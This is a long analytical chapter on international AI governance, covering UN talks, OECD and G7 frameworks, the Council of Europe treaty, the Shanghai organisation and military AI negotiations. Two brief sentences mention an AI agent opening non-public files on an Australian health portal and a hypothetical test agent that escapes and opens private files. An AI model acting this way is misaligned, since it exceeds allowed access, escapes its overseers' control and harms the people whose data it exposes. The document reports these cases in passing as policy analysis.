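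The Dialogue is at step 4 on the outcome scale because it has a mandate, named chairs and a date for its next meeting. It reached that step through the 2025 resolution, since governments adopted no joint text in Geneva. Its place is provisional because the resolution schedules only one more session, and the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact during the session that begins in September 2027.

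The meeting's most tangible product was an expanded online directory of the UN's AI projects and training courses. The directory showed how scattered that work is. A UNESCO official told delegates that only 87 of 623 projects involved more than one UN body.

Many delegates stayed on for the AI for Good Global Summit, which ran at Palexpo from 7 to 10 July. The UN's telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), organises it each year with other UN agencies and the Swiss government. The summit has a different character from the Dialogue, with workshops on subjects such as deepfakes, energy demand and the security of AI agents. It held its own governance meeting on 10 July 2025, before the UN Dialogue existed. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summarises that meeting.

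In 2026 the summit hosted the first meeting of the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic sit on it with presidents and prime ministers. American companies will work with a UN agency on AI while their government rejects UN governance of it. But the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, and on this the companies' commercial interests coincide with the UN's aims.

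### What governments wanted

The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, treats AI as "first and foremost, a development issue". In its statement to the Dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for computing capacity, technology transfer, voluntary funding and long-term support for universities and regulators. It said the Dialogue's success would depend on whether more developing countries gained access to them. Indonesia's minister described the order of priorities as "capacity before compliance". Developing countries accept the need for safeguards, but they do not want to pay to enforce rules on a technology they can barely use.

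China supports this position and wants the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). That principle would help Chinese companies wherever the US urges governments to buy American products. China is also working outside the UN. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and hopes to host.

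The European Union put more weight on evidence. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technical advances at any cost. It also mentioned timely information-sharing and preparedness across borders, the closest any of the four parties came to the incident warnings that the United States and China would discuss in September. But it set a low standard for the meeting, which would succeed if it brought clarity and participants showed they were willing to keep working together.

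The United States took part without changing its position. It sent Katie Strickland, an adviser from the White House science office, while many other countries sent ministers. The G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) reports that she spoke of a new industry whose benefits depend on wide and responsible adoption. In February, Kratsios had told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He said AI adoption could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and centralised control. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative, with the United States supplying its technology to allies.

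The US government also fears that Russia and China would shape any global standards, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) explains. The fear has some basis, because China negotiates at the UN alongside a bloc that makes up most of the membership. But a State Department official in the report saw value in coordinating with other countries on specific harms.

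### A majority without the United States

Supporters of the UN process say that universal membership makes it legitimate, meaning that governments have reason to accept its decisions even when they dislike them. The Group of 77 calls the UN the "most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. Unanimous decisions don't test this claim, so it should be tested on a decision that most states support and the United States opposes.

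The February vote was a mild case of this kind, and the majority prevailed. The panel, which has two American members, was able to take office and publish its report because it needed nothing from Washington. Its members read published research, and the resolution encourages voluntary donations to support their work.

If 150 states instead backed a resolution asking developers to let international experts test frontier models before release, it would be only a recommendation, and American developers would still answer to American law. They might comply voluntarily, or other countries might bar untested models from their markets. The EU is large enough to try this, but most other supporters would struggle, because a government that is asking for computing power and models is in a weak position to refuse them.

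The United States could also question whom the majority represents. The Maldives and India each have one vote in the Assembly, so a majority of states may not represent a majority of people. The consultation before the Dialogue also showed that governments do not necessarily share the priorities of others who follow AI closely. However, the groups that ranked safety first were self-selected and have no better claim to speak for the public.

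The best reply to Washington is that American AI affects people who cannot vote in American elections. When an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian health portal, for example, Australians had an interest in the rules for such agents. An open forum gives affected countries a place to express that interest and a report to cite. This argument supports a right to be heard, which the United States has not denied them, but it does not establish that a majority of countries may decide how an American company releases its models.

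The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. That text will feed into the review of the Compact. Estonia's co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, wants governments to bring named commitments instead of restating principles.

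Child protection is probably the easiest subject for a firm text that Washington would accept. It appears in the co-chairs' summary, and the G7, which includes the United States, adopted a declaration on the online safety of minors in June 2026. Agreeing on a text about testing frontier models will be harder. If the co-chairs insist on consensus, the United States can remove anything that looks like global governance, and the result may resemble the New Delhi declaration. If they accept open dissent, they can write a more precise text, but the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based, will have rejected it.

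## Agreements among allies and regional blocs

Governments that find the UN too slow or too vague can write rules in a smaller, plurilateral group, usually with partners they already work with on trade or defence. Members agree more easily because the government they differ with most is absent. But the agreement does not bind that government, even if its conduct worries them most.

How much China's absence matters depends on the problem. It makes no difference if two allies want to accept each other's tests of a medical AI system. It matters a great deal if they want to limit how dangerous AI models become, because a limit that only the members observe may just slow down their own companies. Most plurilateral texts on AI deal with values, transparency and compatible rules, where a rival's absence matters less.

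### The OECD principles

The OECD's 36 members and six other governments, including Brazil and Argentina, adopted AI principles in Paris in May 2019. Five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI call for benefits to people and the planet, respect for human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. Five recommendations for governments are to fund research, support data and computing infrastructure, create suitable regulation, prepare workers and cooperate internationally.

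The text is general enough for governments with very different laws to accept. For example, it says systems should be safe throughout their life cycle but sets no test for safety. Members revised the principles in May 2024, after chatbots had come into wide use. They added concerns about disinformation and the environment, and said people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that threatens undue harm.

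The principles are not legally binding. The OECD follows them up through a policy observatory that collects AI policies from around the world. The observatory has recorded more than 1,300, most of them non-binding, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi. The principles are therefore at step 4 on the outcome scale. A permanent staff works on them, but a catalogue of policies does not show whether each government has kept its promises.

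Less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its AI principles, ministers from the G20, which includes rivals China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. The non-binding wording made this easy because neither country had to change a law.

### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when Japan chaired the group, and published a code of conduct that October. The code lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including testing for risks before and after release, publishing a system's capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

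In 2024, under Italy's chairmanship, the G7 asked the OECD for ways to "monitor" the voluntary application of the Hiroshima AI code of conduct, as *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) recounts. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, and launched the full reporting system on 7 February 2025.

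Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that, by the framework's launch, had promised to report. Seven are Japanese, including Fujitsu, NTT and Rakuten, and six are American, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. None is European or Chinese. The large number of Japanese companies is probably due in part to their government, which started the process.

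Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. By late 2025 the number had reached 24, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a project at a Mexican university. The organisations include telecommunications companies, consultancies and universities as well as frontier developers.

In the reports, organisations describe how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents, label AI-generated content and spend money on safety research. The OECD analysed the reports in September 2025 and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risk, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. These methods include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and using AI tools to help with the testing.

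The code is at step 5 on the outcome scale because of these reports, but the organisations write them themselves, in narrative form, and the OECD does not certify them. A reader can learn that a company tests its models before release, but not necessarily how many dangerous behaviours the tests found or whether the company delayed a release because of the results. Two companies can also describe the same practice so differently that their reports are hard to compare, although the scheme was partly meant to allow comparison.

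In June 2026 the OECD presented a second version of the scheme at its annual ministerial meeting. It has a simpler form, intended particularly for small and medium-sized companies, according to OECD (2026). OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* set 1 September 2026 as the deadline for reports to count in the next review. The simpler form should bring in more companies, but a small business that uses a chatbot has little to report about severe risks. More detailed answers from the few companies that train frontier models would probably reveal more than reports from dozens of new participants.

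### The EU-US Trade and Technology Council

The European Union, representing 27 countries, and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021. Senior ministers and commissioners met roughly twice a year, while officials worked in ten groups on subjects such as standards, supply chains and export controls.

In December 2022 the council published a roadmap for evaluating AI. The two sides agreed to develop shared terms, cooperate on technical standards, and build tools for measuring the trustworthiness and risks of AI systems. The first result was a list of 65 terms with agreed meanings, published in May 2023 and expanded the following year. Shared definitions are useful because if American and European regulators understand "robustness" differently, the same product may pass a test in one market and fail it in the other.

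The council may also have helped to produce the Hiroshima code. At its meeting in Sweden in May 2023, the EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager proposed a voluntary code for AI companies. The G7, in which both the United States and the EU take part, published one five months later. But Japan had its own reasons to want such a code, so the council was not solely responsible for it.

The council's last known ministerial meeting took place in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. After Trump returned to office, the two sides moved their trade disputes to direct tariff negotiations, and they do not appear to have revived the council. Neither side had to withdraw formally, because no treaty required them to keep meeting. The council was at step 4 while it met. Its shared terms are still available, but the council is not updating them.

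### The EU's talks with China, Japan, South Korea and India

The EU has held digital talks with other partners too. The table covers their main features up to 2025.

| Partner | Forum | Subject on AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | High-level digital dialogue, held in 2020 and 2023 | Each side's approach to AI | No joint text on AI; separate talks on data flows |
| Japan | Digital Partnership, from 2022 | Trustworthy AI, the Hiroshima process | Contacts between the EU's AI Office and Japan's AI safety institute |
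| South Korea | Digital Partnership, from 2022 | AI policy and legislation | Talks on a digital trade agreement; no joint AI rules |
| India | Trade and Technology Council, from 2023 | Trustworthy AI, large language models | Plans for cooperation between the AI Office and India's national AI programme |

None of these forums has produced common rules for AI. The three friendly partners did agree on contacts between officials who work on AI every day, while the dialogue with China remained an exchange of views.

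South Korea later passed an AI law with special duties for "high-impact" systems, a category similar to the EU's "high-risk" systems. Its partnership with the EU may have helped Korean officials understand the European law, but they could also have read it themselves, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the talks had an effect.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention is the most legally ambitious of these agreements. Negotiations began in spring 2022. All 46 members, the EU and 11 other states took part, according to a list published by Alain Berset, the organisation's secretary general. China did not take part, and the Council of Europe had expelled Russia that year over its invasion of Ukraine.

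The negotiators disagreed about whether the treaty should cover companies, even though both rivals were absent. In January 2024 the United States led an effort to limit the treaty's duties to public bodies, and the talks reached a stalemate. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that covered the private sector, according to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), an analysis by the American law firm Akin. The negotiators solved the problem by letting each government choose how to deal with companies.

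If a city used AI to decide who receives housing benefit, the treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024) would require the national government to make sure that the city documents the system, that claimants can get enough information to contest a decision, and that they have a way to complain to an authority. The government would also need rules for assessing and reducing the system's risks throughout its life, and an independent body to oversee compliance. It would have to consider whether to ban uses of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights or democracy.

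If a private bank uses a similar system to decide on loans, the rules depend on the country. Each government must address the risks from private companies, either by applying the treaty's main obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three choices. Norway will apply the obligations to companies. The EU will do so mainly through its AI Act, which regulates AI across the bloc. Ukraine prefers other measures.

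The treaty gives intelligence services more freedom because governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. Those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which an agent escapes and opens private files might meet that condition, but the treaty would leave the developer's government to decide how to treat the company.

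A conference of the parties would supervise the treaty by discussing problems and making recommendations. Each party would report to it within two years of joining and regularly afterwards. Parties would settle disputes through negotiation. The treaty has no court of its own and imposes no fines. GPPi argues that the exemptions for companies and national security will probably make the treaty less effective, but that compromise also opened it to more countries and made it easier to adapt to new technology.

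All five governments that had threatened to stay out eventually signed. By October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify the treaty before it enters into force. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, since it is not a member. None of its 27 countries has signed separately, because the EU is acting for all of them. So for now, the three ratifications must come from a group of 15 signatories that ranges from San Marino to Britain. At least three months must then pass after the fifth ratification, so the treaty cannot enter into force before February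 2027.

The convention stays at step 3 until it enters into force. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) ("Easy to sign, harder to keep") notes that a signature still has some legal effect. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory must not undermine a treaty's purpose while it considers ratification.

Portfolio draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a statement of values. A government gains prestige by signing, but ratification may require a vote in parliament and new laws. Governments may also fear that the conference of the parties will gradually interpret the convention more strictly than they expected. The EU had less to fear because its AI Act already regulates much of what the convention covers.

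Two years is not a long delay for such a treaty. The Council of Europe opened its data protection convention for signature in January 1981, but it did not enter into force until October 1985. Countries in Latin America and Africa later joined. AI models are improving faster now than computers did in the early 1980s, so a similar delay would do more harm.

In retrospect, the concession on companies looks hard to justify. The negotiators weakened the treaty partly to keep the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The United States signed under Biden but has not ratified, and Trump's officials have rejected global governance of AI. Unless that changes, the other parties will have a weaker treaty and the United States will still be outside it.

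### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the 29 countries that signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) ("Led by China") also names Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian founders.

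The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders also promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing, which gave the project some respectability but did not make the organisation part of the UN.

Its powers are much less clear. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty, but Xinhua's account of the signing mentions no voting rules, budget, duties for AI developers or date of entry into force. The organisation might become a place to share training and computing power, which many members want, or it might write technical rules. It belongs at step 3 until it has staff and begins to meet.

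### How the OECD definition spread

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the best evidence that small groups can lead to wider agreement. The 2019 version describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. In the version OECD members adopted in November 2023, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The revision adds "content" to the list of outputs, which better fits chatbots and image generators. It also covers implicit objectives, since training may give a model objectives that nobody wrote down.

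Lawmakers have used both versions. The US Congress used most of the 2019 wording in a law on AI research passed at the start of 2021. The EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI law and a California law, all from 2024, use wording close to the OECD's revised definition. The Council of Europe convention changes only one word of it, from "can" to "may".

The AI Act is the most convincing case because an earlier draft exists. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a definition that relied on a list of programming techniques, including some ordinary statistical methods. The final law dropped the list and moved closer to the OECD's wording. According to its preamble, the definition should align with the work of international organisations to help convergence. The discarded draft and the stated reason are unusually good evidence for step 7 (conduct changed), although the conduct here was only the drafting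 of a law.

The EU's work on the AI Act also influenced the OECD's definition. Most EU countries belong to the OECD, and they were finishing the Act when the OECD revised its definition. The two texts became similar partly because many of the same governments were working on both.

Laws that define AI in the same way can still place different requirements on developers. The American law of 2021 mainly organises research, while the AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on companies for others. A shared definition does save companies from having to work out separately for each law whether their product is AI. But the definition has spread mainly among governments that already supported the OECD principles. China's 2023 rules for generative AI use a different one, based on the ability to produce text, images, audio or video.

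### Rival bodies and the countries between them

The memberships suggest two camps with some overlap.

| Party | OECD principles | G20 principles | Council of Europe convention | Shanghai organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Signed | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Ratified | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Signed | No |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No | Founder, according to Arab48 |
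| Russia | No | Yes | No | Founder |
| China | No | Yes | No | Founder |

The G20 text is the only one that all six accept. It is also among the least demanding, which suggests that rivals most readily accept agreements that require little of them.

Entry rules may make the division harder to overcome. A country outside the Council of Europe that did not help to negotiate the Council's convention can join only by invitation, which requires the consent of every party. Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* omitted this requirement in 2024, reporting that any country could join later if it committed to follow the convention's provisions. Because every party must consent, any one of them could keep China out, even if China were willing to accept all the duties. The preamble also refers to cooperation with states "that share the same values", a condition Beijing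 would probably read as aimed at it.

China might have founded its AI organisation even if the Western groups had admitted it, because the organisation gives Beijing influence over the agenda and a headquarters in Shanghai. A Chinese-led body does not have to become a rival camp. Britain, France and Germany became founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in the 2010s, although Washington had urged its allies to stay out. The AI organisation has so far had less success in attracting Western members. The countries named in reports of its founding include no EU members, and many of its founders have poor relations with Washington or close ties to Beijing.

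The organisations that countries join are therefore stronger evidence of rival camps than the definitions they adopt. A legislature can copy a definition without permission and without endorsing the group that wrote it, whereas joining an organisation is a public choice of partners. But the Shanghai organisation has not yet published rules that conflict with Western ones, so the camps may still differ more in their members than in their rules.

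Brazil could help keep the OECD principles compatible with those of the new Shanghai organisation. If Arab48's list is right, Brazil has adopted the OECD principles and helped found the Shanghai organisation. When the new organisation drafts its own principles, Brazilian officials could propose wording they have already accepted in Paris. China would have little reason to object to the substance, since it endorsed most of the same ideas in the G20 in 2019.

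## Talks on military AI

The UN's Dialogue and scientific panel are not allowed to discuss military AI, so governments discuss it in other forums. People often confuse autonomous weapons, software that advises commanders, and AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, but each is handled in a separate forum, if it has one.

### Weapons, advice and nuclear command

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Such a weapon doesn't have to use AI, and a remotely piloted drone may not be autonomous. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary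 weapons, blinding lasers and other arms.

Some military AI only advises commanders. It might combine drone video with intercepted calls and suggest which building to strike, leaving the decision to an officer. The main forum for discussing this kind of AI is a series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023.

No standing forum exists for talks on AI in nuclear command. At a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi made a narrower statement in Lima in 2024. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject in 2025, but several nuclear-armed states voted against it.

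People can easily mistake a promise about one of these subjects for a promise about all three. For example, a government that renounces autonomous weapons has made no commitment about software that gives its pilots hundreds of targets a day. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in major military action could apply to any of the three.

### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The first REAIM conference, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a "call to action" that about 60 governments endorsed, including the United States and China. They agreed that armed forces should use AI responsibly and in line with international law, and that people remain accountable for decisions made with its help. They also encouraged each other to write national policies and to study risks such as unreliable data and unintended escalation, but the text does not ban or limit any system.

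The United States used the same conference to launch its own declaration, with more specific advice on testing, legal reviews and the ability to switch a system off. More than 50 governments have joined it, but China and Russia have not. The first version said that humans should stay in control of nuclear decisions, but the final version, from November 2023, left this out.

In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a "blueprint for action". It went further than the text from The Hague by listing risk assessments, human involvement and measures to prevent anyone from using AI to acquire weapons of mass destruction. The United States endorsed it, but China, which attended, did not.

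Support then fell sharply. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña conference in February 2026 endorsed its 20 principles, and that the United States and China did not. The endorsers included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for testing, training and clear chains of command. They also encourage governments to share information about national oversight where security allows.

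The decline is smaller than the figures show if more governments endorsed the text afterwards, as happened with the New Delhi declaration. But the loss of the United States matters more than the total, because it had supported both earlier texts and has one of the largest military AI programmes. Reuters reported that strained relations between Washington and its European allies made some delegations hesitant to sign. Governments may also have been more reluctant because the principles had become more concrete. All three texts are at step 3 on the outcome scale, since none requires an army to report what it has done.

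### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts, which has led the work since. The group and the convention's conferences decide by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a decision.

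In 2023 the members asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by the end of 2026. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". Supporters of a treaty could regard the elements as a first draft of one, and opponents as guidance.

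The Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the group for 30 days of formal meetings over three years. He gave delegates a "rolling text" to amend, which forced them to argue over wording instead of repeating general positions. The December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

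The group adopted its final text on 4 September 2026. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons; drafting continues until 2028") summarises its contents, including the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. A weapon is outside the definition if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the moment. For weapons inside it, governments should keep a responsible human chain of command, set suitable limits on target types, area and duration, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily.

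To reach consensus, delegates weakened widely supported provisions at the insistence of states including Russia and the United States, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable and explainable. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that delegates had already complained in January that agreed language on predictability was missing from the draft. Omitting predictability is serious because a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do cannot judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful.

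### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons grew quickly during the year. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states in favour of negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reports that 98 states favoured binding rules by the middle of the Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

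The United States had proposed a non-binding document and a five-year timetable. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's account of the conference papers.

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
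| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Document whose legal nature stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference struggled to begin. Several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the final bargaining went on past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The members never adopted an agenda, but they endorsed the September elements and told the expert group to turn them into a complete document. The group must also recommend whether that document should become a binding protocol.

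Accounts differ on whether the countries agreed to negotiate. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) ("ICRC regrets lack of consensus to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons") says they agreed to open formal negotiations, but the decision avoids the word "negotiate", according to 日本時事新聞. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told the Associated Press that states had agreed merely to talk "for the 14th year", according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

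Drafting a whole document is an advance on drafting its elements, and the group has scheduled further sessions from 1 March 2027. The Geneva talks therefore remain at step 4. Opponents of a treaty can still veto the recommendation in 2028, so the decision has delayed the main dispute without making it easier to settle.

### Vienna and the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have tried to build pressure in forums where no single country can block them. Austria invited all states to a conference on the subject in Vienna in April 2024, and more than 140 sent delegations. Austria published a chair's summary urging governments to negotiate a binding instrument quickly. Because Austria alone was responsible for the summary, it could be blunter than a consensus text, but no government had to accept it.

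The General Assembly decides by majority and also includes the more than 60 UN members outside the CCW. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 152 states in favour. In its 2025 resolution, it asked CCW members to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on them to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The majority has grown since 2023 but no longer includes its most important military power, the United States, which had voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions.

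These votes cannot change the CCW's rules, but supporters could use the same majority to start treaty talks elsewhere. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. South Africa wants a treaty but also warned against moving the talks, because competing forums could deepen divisions between states.

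### What human control requires in three cases

Almost every government says it supports human control, but the phrase can cover very different duties. Russia accepts the principle but insists that each state should choose the form that control takes. On 24 November, four days after the Geneva conference was due to end, Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond its limits (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

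Many warships carry automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, which is too little time for a sailor to study the radar and approve each burst. A rule requiring approval for every shot would ban these guns, and navies would reject it. The crew controls the gun beforehand by deciding when to turn on automatic fire, where to allow it and what counts as a target.

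A rule for such weapons would have to regulate those settings and specify when the crew must turn off automatic fire. It would need to be strictest where friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified a British and an American aircraft as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The September elements partly meet this need by calling for limits on targets, area and duration, but they let each government choose those limits.

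In the second case, AI produces a list of 300 targets and an officer approves all of them in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each. The officer chooses the targets and the timing, so this may fall outside the Geneva definition, even though the AI does nearly all the work. A rule against attacks without human approval would not prevent this, because the officer approves them.

A useful rule would require that the officer can see the evidence behind each suggestion, has enough time to examine it and can refuse without penalty. Someone must also check that the review works. If an officer rejects nothing, the suggestions may all be sound, or the officer may have stopped reading them. An army could test this in exercises by adding targets it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officer catches. None of the three REAIM texts sets a minimum review time or calls for such a test.

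In the third case, which the Lima statement allows, an AI system reports an attack and a president must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. If every screen in the room shows the output of the same model, the president has no independent reason to doubt it. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing.

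Petrov's example suggests that a rule should preserve at least one source of warning that does not pass through the AI, and should protect the option to wait. That option depends more on the weapons than on the software, since a government that expects its missiles to survive a first strike can wait when it doubts a warning.

### The dispute over a binding treaty

Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law is enough. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. Russia says it has seen no convincing argument for further restrictions. Austria replies that without a treaty, states will develop many different national interpretations. The laser protocol supports Austria's case, because governments agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind before any army had used them, even though the same general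 law already applied.

The United States also argues that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology changes and would not need ratification. Ratification can take years, but the US timetable would not have produced even a first version until the end of 2029, two years later than Austria's group wanted a draft protocol. Switzerland has suggested a compromise that combines a binding treaty with political commitments. Governments could then put the basic prohibitions in the treaty and update the technical guidance separately.

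The US and Russian governments both say that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians, for instance through more accurate attacks. This is a good reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, but the ICRC proposes banning only unpredictable systems and those that directly target people, and restricting the rest. The accuracy argument is weak against the first ban, because nobody can rely on the accuracy of an unpredictable weapon. It is stronger against the second, since a system might in some circumstances identify a fighter better than a frightened soldier would. Supporters of that ban have to show that the risk of error, or the objection to letting a machine choose a person to kill, outweighs this possible gain.

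The hardest objection is that a protocol would not bind countries that stay outside it. Japan has long wanted rules that include the states with the most advanced technology, and 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without the United States, China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan but not its neighbours. The mine ban offers some evidence for both sides. Most of the world joined it after 1997 without those four powers, and it made the weapon disreputable even in the armies of some countries that never signed. But in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia, which had stayed out.

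A treaty on autonomous weapons could come under similar strain sooner. An army that gives up mines can use other defences instead, but one that requires human approval may lose whenever its enemy's machines react faster. Supporters would have a stronger case if they began with weapons that offer little military advantage, such as those whose behaviour commanders cannot predict. The ICRC told the Review Conference that a ban on these weapons had wide support, but the September text no longer included it.

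## Unofficial talks between scientists and former officials

American and Chinese experts have discussed AI in nuclear command in a private series of Track 2 meetings that began in 2019. Governments have no standing forum for the subject. Since 2023, scientists from China and the West have met in another series to discuss how to keep advanced AI under control. The organisers of both series hope to influence governments, and some participants say they already have.

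### How a private meeting works

A think tank, university or foundation usually convenes a Track 2 meeting, chooses the participants and finds the money. Brookings and Tsinghua University held their dialogue on AI in national security in neutral countries, with private funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Private money allows talks to continue when governments are on bad terms. It also gives conveners and donors a say in who counts as an expert.

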